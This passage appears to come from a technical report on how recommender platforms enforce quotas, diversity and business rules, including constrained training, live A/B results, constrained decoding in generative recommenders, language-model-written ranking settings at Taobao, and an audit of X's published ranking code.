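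The live test may overstate the learned target's advantage, because Feijer and colleagues compared it with the personal 90-day target rather than the stronger baseline, a fixed mix that is the same for everyone. On past data, the learned target beat the 90-day target by 7.2% in overall accuracy but beat the fixed mix by only 2.8%, which implies that the fixed mix was about 4% more accurate than the 90-day target. Switching to a learned target also weakens calibration as a rule. A listener could check a list against a 70/30 history, but the learned target comes from a network trained to get people to play something, so it places no independent limit on engagement.

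### Putting the condition into training

Engineers can also train the ranker itself to meet a condition, which saves adjusting every list afterwards. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) does this for two groups of items that should get similar exposure. If *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the groups' average exposures, the gap between them is *g* = |*E*₀ − *E*₁|, and training looks for the model with the lowest ranking loss among those whose gap is at most ε. In the basic version of this method, training alternates between two steps:

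lower [ranking loss + λ × (*g* − ε)] by adjusting the model

replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (*g* − ε))

The multiplier λ rises when the gap is above the limit and falls when it is below, at a rate set by η. If the limit is 0.01, the gap is 0.04 and η is 5, λ grows by 0.15. Each step uses only a small batch of data, so the measured gap is noisy. To allow for this noise, the 2026 method trains to a stricter limit than necessary and then accepts any gap up to 0.015.

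Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a whole session or a longer period:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

The constrained quantity might be the number of posts a user hides, or the shortfall in views for new creators. OneRec's hand-written rewards for business aims resemble a fixed bonus, which engineers set before they know its effect. With a constraint, they would specify the result they want, and training would adjust the bonus to reach it.

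Both versions control an average, so a model can meet a target of one local story per list by giving half its users two and the other half none. The condition may also fail when the supply of items or the mix of users changes after training. The table compares these methods with a hard constraint that the system checks on each finished list.

| Method | What holds for every list | What holds on average |
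|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint on the finished list | The stated minimum or maximum, if enough items qualify | The same |
| Greedy re-ranking for diversity | No fixed amount of variety | Similar items are spread further apart |
| Calibration | No fixed mix | Lists move towards the target mix |
| Constrained training or reinforcement learning | Nothing | The condition, within a tolerance, on data like the training data |

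A platform that needs to meet constraints both on average and in each list can train the ranker for the average and check each list at the end. Generative recommenders can also apply conditions while producing the items.

### What diversity costs in live tests

In offline tests, constraints nearly always seem to reduce accuracy, because they move some of the logged choices down the list. Live tests are a better guide but are rarer. Of the 53 papers on calibration that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, only one tested it on a running service. In that test, calibration promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate.

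Large platforms have published several tests of diversity, and most found no loss. *DEGR* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the home page of the Chinese retailer JD. A new re-ranker raised a click-through measure by 1.22% with a diversity constraint and by 0.72% without it. Page views rose by 0.20% in both versions. The constraint therefore accounted for 0.50 percentage points of the click-through gain, though a week is too short to tell whether that gain lasts.

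The most detailed test is a Pinterest experiment on skin tone in fashion recommendations, described in *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025). Pinterest's ranker looked for images similar to the one a user had clicked, and similarity included skin tone, so a photograph of a light-skinned model led mostly to more photographs of light-skinned models. In the experiment, Pinterest used a determinantal point process to balance four ranges of skin tone. The data cover about 639,000 users in six countries, split evenly, from 28 March to 28 April 2023.

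Engagement with images of people with deeper skin tones rose by 15%, and overall activity did not change. People saw more of these images, so some of that rise was inevitable. A more informative result is the 11% increase in overall activity among users who had already been seeking out a mix of skin tones. The effects were still present nine months after Pinterest introduced the change, so novelty is an unlikely explanation.

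A platform can also make its recommendations more diverse without a constraint. *ConAlign* (2026) corrects for the bias in Kuaishou's logs during training. In a long test, daily users rose by 0.069%, a diversity measure by 0.097% and completed plays by 0.277%. The gain in users is barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.13%, but it is in the same direction as the results of the tests at JD and Pinterest.

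### When engagement falls first and retention rises later

Other constraints do reduce engagement at first. Many platforms lower the scores of items with poor quality ratings. Quality here means a score that is the same for every viewer, such as the probability that a headline is clickbait. It can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their judgements or a hand-written rule. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop where many platform employees said they had found that items with higher predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality, especially for political and health content. A quality penalty therefore lowers the ranking of posts that people would have clicked.

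*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on what happens next, drawing on a later workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 platforms. The table lists two of its cases alongside Pinterest's home feed test, which He and colleagues report.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms, including those for clickbait, for some users | After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active than others |
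| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it had recovered and was above that of the comparison group |
| Pinterest removed the diversity step from its home feed | On the first day, people saved more posts | By the second week, they saved fewer |

Facebook and Pinterest removed a constraint and YouTube added one, and in all three cases the constraint lowered engagement at first and raised it later. In a separate Pinterest test, removing the determinantal point process lowered a time-spent measure by more than 2% after the first week. He et al. suggest that the harm grows partly because people's reactions to a narrower feed become training data, which leads the ranker to narrow the feed further.

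Some benefits also take time to appear because people change their habits slowly. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. After YouTube diversified its home page, the number of people who watched at least one video a day kept rising for more than four months.

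Most of the participants thought that complete reversals were rare and overrepresented in published work because they are interesting. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But two months would have been too short to catch the reversal at Facebook, and the participants named quality signals as one of the few areas where reversals are more common. The evidence for the individual cases is thin. Facebook's two-year result comes from a journalist's book and YouTube's from a quotation in another, and neither company has published the full experiment.

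The tests suggest that moderate diversity constraints often cause no loss that a platform can measure, and that a small early loss from a quality penalty is weak evidence against the penalty. They don't show that the same is true of stronger constraints. The worked example suggests it isn't, since each additional local item replaces one with a higher score. Companies are also more likely to publish tests that went well.

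A quota for new creators makes recommendations worse for viewers today in return for more videos later. The usual A/B test can't measure that benefit, or harms to society, because both groups of viewers watch the same creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes how Kwai, a video app with more than 10 million creators, split its creators into groups instead. Kwai counted how many of each group's new videos reached 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 views, because the number of active creators changes too slowly to detect in a single experiment.

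### Conditions that no list can meet

The worked example has only two local items, so a requirement of three can't be met. With a bonus of 0.3, both are already in the list, and a bonus of 10 would produce the same list. In constrained training, the multiplier would keep rising and the model would keep losing accuracy without ever meeting the requirement.

Conditions can also conflict, as the rules for financial products did. If D and E come from the same newspaper, a rule requiring two local items conflicts with a rule allowing only one item per publisher. Designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Jannach and Abdollahpouri (2023), in *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems*, note that a system can also relax a condition on its own and show items that meet only part of the request.

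Pinterest had a milder version of this problem. It used to filter out borderline content, which made the feed worse when there was nothing suitable to fill the gaps. That was one reason for the spacing penalty, which can be outweighed when the alternatives are poor, so Pinterest can no longer guarantee that two such posts will never appear together.

### Items with the wrong label

A constraint acts on labels, which often come from another learned model. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks C as local. The original list of A, B and C now meets the requirement for one local item without lowering the total, so the multiplier falls to zero, even though the reader gets no local news. If two local items are required, the system picks A, C and D for a total of 2.2, whereas a list with two real local items would total 2.0.

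The errors concentrate in the items that fill the quota, because the optimiser meets the condition in the way that lowers the ranking score least, often by choosing a mislabelled popular item. A classifier that is right for 90% of all items can therefore be wrong about far more than 10% of the items that fill the quota. A constraint that seems not to lower the ranking score may mean that the labels are bad, and engineers can only find out by having people check the items that were shown.

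Pinterest's experiment used a classifier that sorts images into four skin-tone ranges, so its results describe balance as the classifier measured it. Labels can also depend on an arbitrary threshold. The one live test of calibration needed one to separate popular from less popular items, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that a poor choice can make the intervention too weak to have a measurable effect.

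### Quotas filled with weak items

E has the lowest score of the five and enters the example list only because the rule requires two local items. A quota doesn't ensure that the items filling it are good. Adding a minimum score of 0.55 would exclude E, but then no list could meet the quota.

The problem is sharper for new items, whose low scores may only reflect a lack of data. Alibaba sets aside a budget of views for them, and *AliBoost* (2025) describes one rule that gives more views to items that do well and another that drops items that do badly. When Alibaba removed the rule for dropping items, the click-through rate of the new items fell by more than 6%, the return on the budget by more than 8%, and the number that became popular by more than 11%. When it removed the rule for promoting items, the return fell by more than 13%. Much of the budget's value thus came from using the items'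 early performance to decide which ones got more views.

Quotas also affect what creators make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) cites a field study in which creators who received extra exposure made significantly more videos without lowering their quality. It also argues that a more accurate recommender can discourage creators from producing, which would eventually hurt viewers too.

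The form of the guarantee affects newcomers' incentive to produce better work. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models newcomers who decide how much effort to put in before they join. Each gets a guaranteed number of views, and more after passing a test. To use invented figures, if the guarantee is 1,000 views and passing brings another 9,000, a creator with a 10% chance of passing can expect 1,900 views, and one with a 50% chance can expect 5,500. If the platform instead gave every newcomer 3,000 views, better work would bring no extra exposure, although it could still earn more from each view.

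### Boosts that retrain the ranker

Even a feasible constraint with accurate labels can have the opposite of its intended effect, because the ranker learns from what people are shown under the constraint. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform to encourage users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and compared them with the other users.

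During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues found that the ranker had been showing some of these users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Its logs contained few reactions to such videos, so it was unlikely to correct this. The campaign added the missing reactions, and the ranker kept recommending related videos after the reminders ended.

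The experiment establishes that the campaign raised use. The explanation is less certain, although changes in what users were shown afterwards support it. The rule's writers chose the videos for their message about sleep, but the ranker apparently learned that these viewers liked celebrities. Excluding reactions to boosted videos from the training data might have prevented the lasting effect, but probably not the rise during the campaign.

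## Rules inside generative recommenders

Engineers usually apply quotas and spacing rules to scored candidates before the user sees the list. A generative recommender may have no such step, because one model can pick the items, order them and send the result to the screen. Engineers then have to apply their rules while the model generates, build them into its training, or have another model write the rules.

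*OneTrans-GSR* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this change at a shopping service run by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The service's lists mix products, short videos, livestreams and advertisements. Hand-written rules once spaced out similar items, filled quotas, removed duplicates and boosted advertisements. Now a single network picks from an earlier ranker's candidates one at a time until the list is full, and no later program rearranges the result.

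Models that generate item codes, as OneRec does, have the further problem that most possible codes match no item. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGR*, put the number of possible codes in production systems above 10¹⁶ and the number of real items at 10 to 100 million. Engineers could discard codes that match no item or break a rule after the model generates them, but Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, warn that the model may use all its computation on forbidden items and leave none that can be recommended.

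### Blocking items during generation

Constrained decoding applies the rules at every step of generation. For item codes, the system stores the permitted codes as a tree. If those codes are 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3, the first part can only be 1 or 3. After a 3, the next part must be 1, and the last can be 2 or 3. The system sets the score of every other choice to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

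Su and colleagues used this method at YouTube to restrict a model to about 20 million videos from the previous seven days, and every video the model proposed met the rule. When YouTube added the model as an extra source of candidates for a short-video feed, views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%. An extra supply of fresh videos would be expected to have this effect, but the click-through rate also rose, by 0.15%. The checks took 0.25% of the model's running time, whereas an earlier version that ran them on a separate processor had doubled the running time.

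The system can remove forbidden choices before or after it turns scores into probabilities, and the order can affect the result. Suppose two partial codes each have a probability of 0.3, and a rule forbids continuations that account for half of the second code's probability. The permitted continuations of that code total 0.15 if the system removes the forbidden ones afterwards, but 0.3 if it removes them first, which makes the permitted ones more likely to be selected. On film ratings, Yang and colleagues found that the two orders returned 99.9% of the same items. But their rule excluded only empty codes, to which a trained model gives little probability. A rule against old videos excludes far more, so the order could matter more.

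A guarantee about codes may not extend to the items they represent. *GRACE* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta advertising system in which each code stands for a cluster of ads, and advertisers specify who may see each ad. The system permits a code if at least one ad in the cluster is eligible for the user, even if the others are not. Checking eligibility during generation raised the share of generated ads that passed from 23.55% to 40.42%, so Meta still needs an exact filter at the end.

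The permitted set can also change with each request. In food delivery, it depends on the customer's location, the weather and the traffic. *Generative Retrieval under Real-Time Supply Constraints in Local Commerce* (2026) describes a system that builds a new index of eligible codes for each request. In tests on past cases, more of the merchants it proposed passed the later checks, but filtering by location remained unsolved.

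Netflix applies the method to a whole homepage. In *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), one model generates both the rows and the titles in them. Each row or title is a single symbol, so a rule translates directly into a list of forbidden symbols. To pin a row of popular games in second place, the system forbids every other symbol at that position. In a comedy row, it forbids every title that isn't a comedy.

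In an A/B test, the model raised Netflix's core engagement measure by 0.24% and cut response time by 20%. It still chose from the old system's candidates, which already met many rules, such as eligibility. The mix of titles, such as the balance between films and series, also shifted in ways Netflix had not intended. Constrained decoding enforces only written rules, and apparently none of them covered that mix.

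### A spacing rule in three steps

ByteDance's system combines mandatory rules and preferences in one formula. At each step, candidate *i* gets the score

*z*(*i*) = *s*(*i*) + δ(*i*) + *m*(*i*)

where *s* is the network's own score, given the user and the items already placed. The term δ adds up the adjustments from preferences, and *m* is 0 for a permitted item and minus infinity for a forbidden one, such as an item already in the list. The probability of choosing *i* is exp(*z*(*i*)) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all candidates.

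Suppose a rule allows at most one livestream in any three consecutive places. Livestreams A and B score 2.00 and 1.95, and products C and D score 1.90 and 1.80. For simplicity, the network's scores stay fixed and the system always takes the highest-scoring item.

| Place | No rule | Preference with a penalty of 0.1 | Mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (2.00) | A (2.00) | A (2.00) |
| 2 | B (1.95) | C (1.90), because B falls to 1.85 | C (1.90), because B is forbidden |
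| 3 | C (1.90) | B (1.85), ahead of D (1.80) | D (1.80), because B is forbidden |

The penalty delays the second livestream by one place but doesn't keep it off the list. ByteDance's real penalty is also 0.1, but its effect is weaker than the table suggests because the system draws items at random according to their probabilities. If only B and D were left for the third place, the penalty would lower B's chance from 54% to 51%. The system draws 32 lists in this way and shows the one with the highest total probability.

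Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of handling the rules. Two used the rules as a reward during training, either added to the main reward or scaled separately. The third applied the rules only during generation. The predicted gains come from a reward model and are relative to the lists the old system showed.

| Where the rules act | Violations, content type | Violations, category spacing | Predicted gain in clicks | Predicted gain in sales value |
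|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, added to the main one | 3.97% | 2.10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reward, scaled separately | 3.08% | 2.01% | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| Generation only | 0.11% | 0.30% | 7.0% | 26.6% |

Applying the rules during generation cut violations by a factor of about 7 to 28 compared with the separate reward. A penalty of 0.1 could hardly have caused that reduction alone, so the mandatory rules probably account for most of it. The differences in predicted gains are smaller than the day-to-day variation, so there is no clear sign that stricter compliance made the lists worse.

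The predicted gains are a weak guide to real ones, though. In a live test of two other versions, the one with the higher predicted gain in sales value (33.7% against 28.7%) had the smaller real gain (1.41% against 2.63%). The deployed system uses both the separate reward and the rules during generation. Its violation rate is unclear because Cheng and colleagues list the same predicted gains for it as for the separate reward.

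They give several reasons why some violations remain. The count includes violated preferences, which the system may override, and requests whose candidates could not have met the rules. The system also checks each rule separately. Suppose a list of three must contain a livestream and an item from a new seller, and no candidate is both. If the first two items are neither, each rule can still be met on its own, so both checks pass. But the last item can satisfy only one rule, and if both are mandatory, the system forbids every candidate.

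Checking whole lists avoids this problem. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* describes a system that builds lists with two ads, one ad or none, and drops any sequence as soon as it breaks a rule. This is practical only because the cap on ads leaves few lists to try.

The network had learned some of what the rules do. With the preference adjustments switched off, its lists were about as varied as the old system's but repeated ignored categories 3.4% more often. With the adjustments on, the lists covered 6.9% more categories than the old system's and repeated ignored ones 7.7% less often.

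In a week-long A/B test, the new system raised sales value per user by 2.63%, advertiser value by 2.06% and the repurchase rate by 2.03%, and it cut response time by 13%. Both groups had the same business rules, so these gains come from the new way of building lists and don't measure the effect of the rules. Separate tests measured the effect of one adjustment, a bonus for advertisements. Each increase in the bonus raised advertiser value, but fewer users made a purchase at every bonus level tested than with no bonus.

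### Rewards for following a rule

OneRec's engineers put two rules into its training. The first, the format reward, targets invalid codes, which don't correspond to any video. According to *OneRec Technical Report*, reinforcement learning had reduced the share of valid codes to less than half. The engineers' explanation is that when training makes a poor video less likely, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. Many other valid codes also become less likely, until the model can barely distinguish them from invalid ones.

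The engineers apply the format reward to five of every 128 codes the model generates. It makes valid codes more likely and leaves out invalid ones, because penalties had caused the model to generate invalid codes in the first place. When the engineers chose the five most probable codes, those soon became 100% valid, but the valid share of all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to follow the rule only for the codes being checked. When they chose five at random, the valid share of all 128 climbed to 95% and stayed there. Time in the app rose by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%, so the rule improved the service. However, about six codes in every 128 still matched no item, and a tree of permitted codes would have prevented all of these.

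The second rule, the industrial reward, targets content farms, accounts that mostly post recycled or clipped videos. Without a filter after generation, OneRec showed significantly more of these videos than the old system had. The engineers set a target share for them. Whenever the actual share exceeds it, training uses

adjusted reward = α × P-Score

for these videos, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose four videos score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last comes from a content farm, and α is 0.5. Its reward falls to 0.3, just below the new average of 0.325. Training would have made this video more likely and now makes it slightly less likely.

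Views of content-farm videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. Kuaishou's engineers call such precise adjustment fundamentally unavailable in traditional systems. That seems overstated, since a conventional ranker can directly scale down the scores of these videos, as X does with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The engineers disclose neither α nor the target share, so outsiders can't tell whether the 9.59% fall met the target.

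The formula also has a gap. Training rescales the scores within each user's set of videos, so halving every score changes nothing if all of a user's candidates come from content farms. The rule would then have no effect on the people who see the most of this material.

Rewards can also interfere with each other. When ByteDance simply added its rule reward to the main one, violations rose late in training. Scaling the two separately kept violations lower, but they still exceeded 3% for content types. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that training signals can encourage a model to follow rules but can't guarantee it. In reinforcement learning experiments that it has not yet tested on users, Netflix uses a reward to discourage placing important rows too low on the page and constrained decoding to enforce the strict rules.

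### Rules written by a language model

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, keeps its existing ranking system and has a language model write that system's settings. *MetaStrategy* (Lai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a summary of the user's interests and recent actions, along with the available items and business limits, and then writes a short file with five parts.

| Part of the file | What it sets | Allowed values |
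|---|---|---|
| Objective weights | The importance of clicks, item-page views, purchases and sales value | −2 to 2 for each |
| Content types | Preferences among six types, such as ads, videos and livestreams | −2 to 2 for each |
| Categories | Preferences among product categories | −2 to 2 for each |
| Experience limits | How strictly to limit repeated exposure, past purchases and the density of some content | −2 to 2 for each |
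| Position policies | Whether to switch on preset rules for the top places | On or off |

The model never outputs specific products. Fixed code extracts the file, checks that every part is present and every value allowed, and translates the values into settings for the existing software. It applies these settings to only one list-builder. A learned evaluator then chooses which list to show from that builder's and those of about ten others. If a new file fails the checks, Taobao keeps the last valid one or uses a default.

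These checks matter because language models can be poor at following a format. Before training, the small model that Taobao later deployed produced a usable result for 4.39% of requests. Training raised this to 98.03%, and the checks handle the remaining requests.

In a seven-day A/B test in July 2026, with millions of users in each group, clicks rose by 2.11%, item-page views by 3.12% and the total value of transactions by 2.83%. The number of transactions fell by 0.24%, which is not statistically significant, so the increase in value came from transactions that were about 3% larger on average. Users also saw 1.49% more items, which accounts for most of the rise in clicks, as clicks per item shown rose by about 0.6%.

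The MetaStrategy list won 27.93% of the contests. The other group had no additional list-builder, so the test can't separate the value of the model's choices from that of having an extra list. An offline comparison suggests that the extra list matters. Adding a larger, untrained model improved the winning list's score by 0.34%, compared with 0.73% for the trained small model.

### Can anyone follow the generated files?

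Each file is easy to read, so someone investigating a complaint could see, for example, that the model had raised the weight on sales value and lowered the weight on clicks. Engineers can limit any field, and an auditor with access to all the files could count how many favour advertisements.

Predicting a list from its file is much harder. The parts can override each other, so changing the weight on clicks may not affect the top places if a position policy already controls them. A value of 2 means only "much more than usual", so a reader also needs the predictions of several neural networks and the code that translates the value. Even then, the user sees the resulting list in only about 28% of cases, when another network selects it.

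There are also too many files for anyone to read. The four objective weights allow 625 combinations and the six content types allow 15,625, so these two parts alone can produce nearly 10 million different settings. Taobao serves hundreds of millions of people a day with this system, though there are fewer files than requests because it reuses a user's file until the circumstances have changed enough. The files also contain no explanation for the values the model assigns.

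The model often gave different requests the same objective weights. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the small version used one combination for 59.9% of requests, which raised item-page views but lowered purchases and sales value. A larger version used one combination for 76.8%. Lai and colleagues treated this repetition as a fault and a sign that the model was exploiting the evaluator's fixed preferences. They required a larger model to outperform its own most common settings, then trained the small model to learn from larger ones, which reduced the small model's most common combination to 33.0% of requests. This made the system more personalized but harder to understand, because a single setting that covers three-quarters of requests is close to a general rule that people could learn.

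### Comparing the three methods

| | Constrained decoding | Rules as rewards | Files written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Complete for a mandatory rule about single items, if the labels are right; several quotas can conflict | None; OneRec reached 95% valid codes | Every file in use has permitted values; the old software still applies the hard limits |
| Readability | People can read the rule and check the list against it | People can read the reward but not what the model learned from it | People can read each file but not the reasons for it |
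| Ease of change | Takes effect at the next request, or when engineers rebuild the index | Takes effect gradually, through training | Limits change with the fixed code; the model's habits change only with training |
| Effect on quality | No clear loss in ByteDance's offline test; a small rise in clicks at YouTube | Slightly more time in the app with the format reward; no change with the industrial one | More clicks and larger transactions, with no clear change in their number |

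The effects on quality come from different services and comparisons, so they can't show which method is best. The methods differ more clearly in what they guarantee. A legal ban or an age limit needs constrained decoding or a filter on the finished list, since even a 1% failure rate would affect many people on a large platform. A reward suits aims that allow exceptions, such as showing fewer recycled videos, since a fixed ban might remove some videos that people value.

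Changing a rule can take longer than the table suggests. ByteDance applies the same rules in training and in live use, so the network learns to build good lists under them. If an engineer adds a mandatory rule later, every new list will follow it, but the network won't have been trained with it. The network might place the best products early and leave only weak ones for the positions where the rule restricts the choice.

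## What outsiders can check and what the law requires

ByteDance, Kuaishou and Taobao describe their rules in papers, and readers have to take the descriptions on trust. X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommender's code, so it offers the best test of how much outsiders can learn by reading it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, ran this test. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had read source code, a study of news apps.

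Their audit covers the older repository, which Twitter made public in March 2023 and X last updated substantially in September 2025. They did not study the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, because they had already begun the audit and X's help pages still referred to the older code. Their counts therefore don't describe the code X publishes now, but their method applies to any recommender whose code is available.

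### Working backwards from the feed

The older repository has about 615,000 lines across dozens of services, and it omits the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision upstream, because reading the whole repository would have taken very long. They used X's public statements only to decide which components to inspect. They set aside code that the feed never reaches, followed each remaining signal to its source, and recorded every place where tracing it further required something outside the released code. Claude helped them find references across files, and they checked each finding against the code themselves.

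They sorted the components into four tiers.

| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an author's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor of 0.75 for strangers' posts, which X can override |
| Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what kind of answer comes back | Grok's annotations of each post |
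| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation formula is 130 + 5.21 × ln(*r*), rounded and kept between 0 and 100, where *r* measures an account's standing in the network of who follows whom. An account with an *r* of one in a million gets 58, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but the 2025 feed uses the score only as an input to its ranking model, so people outside X can't tell how much a reputation of 58 affects ranking.

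An auditor can list every step the released code applies to a post and still not know whether a particular viewer will see it. Bekavac and Mayer traced how the system would score a paying subscriber's reply for someone who doesn't follow the author. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it, and outsiders can fully inspect both rules. It then attaches the author's checkmark, a measure of how well the post suits the viewer, and possibly Grok's annotations, all of which come from services outside the release. Navi, a model that is also outside the release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code adds up these predictions using weights whose values it doesn't contain. By default, it then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25% of the original score.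 Up to four filters may then remove the reply if Grok has flagged it as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something that X has not released.

| What is missing | Tier | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | Interface only | How posts are scored, and how much a checkmark counts |
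| Phoenix, then an alternative ranking model | Interface only | Whether and how it ranks posts |
| The service that scores similarity of interests | Interface only | How interests enter the ranking |
| Settings and data behind the reputation score | Parameter-dependent | How reputation enters the ranking |
| Grok's model and prompts for annotating posts | Interface only | How Grok arrives at a label |
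| Definitions of Grok's labels, including political ones | Opaque | The full set of labels |
| Codes for Grok's topics | Interface only | Which topic each score refers to |
| The source of the evergreen table | Opaque | What makes a post evergreen |
| The source of the evergreen video index | Interface only | Which videos X can retrieve regardless of age |
| The source of gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | Opaque | How accounts get them |
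| The video product behind a carousel in the feed | Opaque | How X filters and ranks those videos |
| Live values of the 30 ranking weights | Parameter-dependent | Which actions X rewards |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Parameter-dependent | Which components run at all |

The formula reveals little without its weights, even though it looks complete. The code sets all 30 weights to zero, which would give every post a base score of zero, so the live system must get its weights from somewhere else. The code does set limits on the weights, but they are too wide to help, since 22 of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000.

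The code lists labels that Grok gives posts, such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop", but doesn't define them. Publishing the prompts would help, although a language model may label the same post differently the second time. X stores and reuses each label, so an auditor would need the stored label as well as the prompt to explain a past decision.

One label records whether a post leans left, right or neither. A comment in the code describes it as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses it. If X turns on a logging switch that is off by default, the system records how many posts of each kind it served, together with the viewer's ID. European privacy law gives special protection to information about political opinions. The code supports X's statement that the label doesn't affect ranking, but outsiders can't tell from it whether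 some unreleased service reads the log.

X's 2025 code contains extra routes by which evergreen posts could reach the feed, including one across national borders. All the routes are off by default, and posts in the main pipeline still have to be under 48 hours old. If X turned the routes on, whoever fills the table of evergreen posts would decide which posts deserve more distribution, using criteria that neither users nor auditors can see.

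### Code that nothing runs

The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around one main pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Those files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code no longer defines. The undefined settings include 17 engagement weights, a rule that let verified authors bypass a check on posts from strangers, and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses.

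Nothing in the rebuilt feed calls the competitor filters, so they aren't evidence that X was suppressing its rivals in 2025 and hiding the details, though a reader who found them could easily conclude that. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have made such mistakes themselves if they hadn't checked which code the feed can reach. They could tell that the 36 settings were left over from older code, not hidden details of the current feed, because all of them appear in the July 2023 version.

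Old code isn't necessarily dead. A recommendation service from 2023 that puts subscribers' posts first by default is still in the release, and the released push-notification service still calls it. The check follows the connections in the published code, but X's live system may be connected differently. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms publish a list of which pipelines run, which would take little effort and reveal few secrets.

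### What the August release added

The August 2026 release included the ranking weights, which had been the largest gap. It covers a rewritten system, so some of the 13 dead ends have no exact counterpart in it. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the new code, lists what X still withholds, and Mick adds one item based on later updates.

| Gap in the 2025 code | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Published, with changes in later updates |
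| Ranking model | Phoenix's design published; the live model's trained parameters withheld |
| Classifier prompts | Withheld |
| Labelling rules | Main families of rules published; some files withheld, and several cut-offs replaced with 9.99 |
| On/off switches | Many published; the last one for the reply-bait penalty withheld |

Outsiders can now fully inspect the published weights. X has blanked out the cut-offs, so a reader can see that a post above some level of severity gets a label but not what that level is. Outsiders can still see only the interfaces of the classifiers. X also withholds the advertising auction, the live retrieval server and the code that builds each user's history of actions. That history matters a great deal because the model uses it to rank posts.

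Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some parts themselves, such as the ranker, according to the report quoted on Slashdot. With the small trained version of Phoenix from May, a researcher can change one input and see how the predictions change, although the live model may behave differently.

X offers some users a file of labels that shows what the system did to their own posts, which the code can't show. Social Media Today reports that X limits the file to people who posted at least ten times in the past month, and that it began with a random group of accounts at least a year old. One file can't reveal a bias because there is nothing to compare it with, but a researcher who had files from a thousand users could check whether some groups get the spam label more often than others who post similar things.

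### Does X run the code it publishes?

In July 2026 Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review. X would also invite outside reviewers to confirm that the public code matches what runs on its servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). On 25 July the Chinese technology site IT Home noted that X had named no auditors and described no procedure. X does not appear to have published any such confirmation since the August release.

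It is hard to confirm that the published system matches the running one. SpaceXAI, which publishes the code, invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) warns that publishing the running weights alone could create a risk of fraud and would not establish which system they belonged to. Tang, writing mainly about AI laboratories, suggests reproducible builds as a better model, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, then shows whether two copies are identical.

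If X adopted this, an outsider could compile the public code and compare its hash with the running program's hash, but someone independent would have to read the running program's hash from X's servers. The comparison would miss any settings that X changes while the program runs. In the 2025 code, those settings included every ranking weight and could differ between groups of users in an experiment.

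Users can catch some mismatches between the code and the feed without X's help. If the code drops every post over 48 hours old and an older post turns up in the main ranked feed, then either the code or someone's reading of it is wrong. Strict rules are easy to test this way because one exception is enough to show a mismatch. A weight is much harder to test because almost any order of posts is compatible with a weight of 5 on replies if the predictions are unknown.

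### Reading finds boosts, testing finds biases

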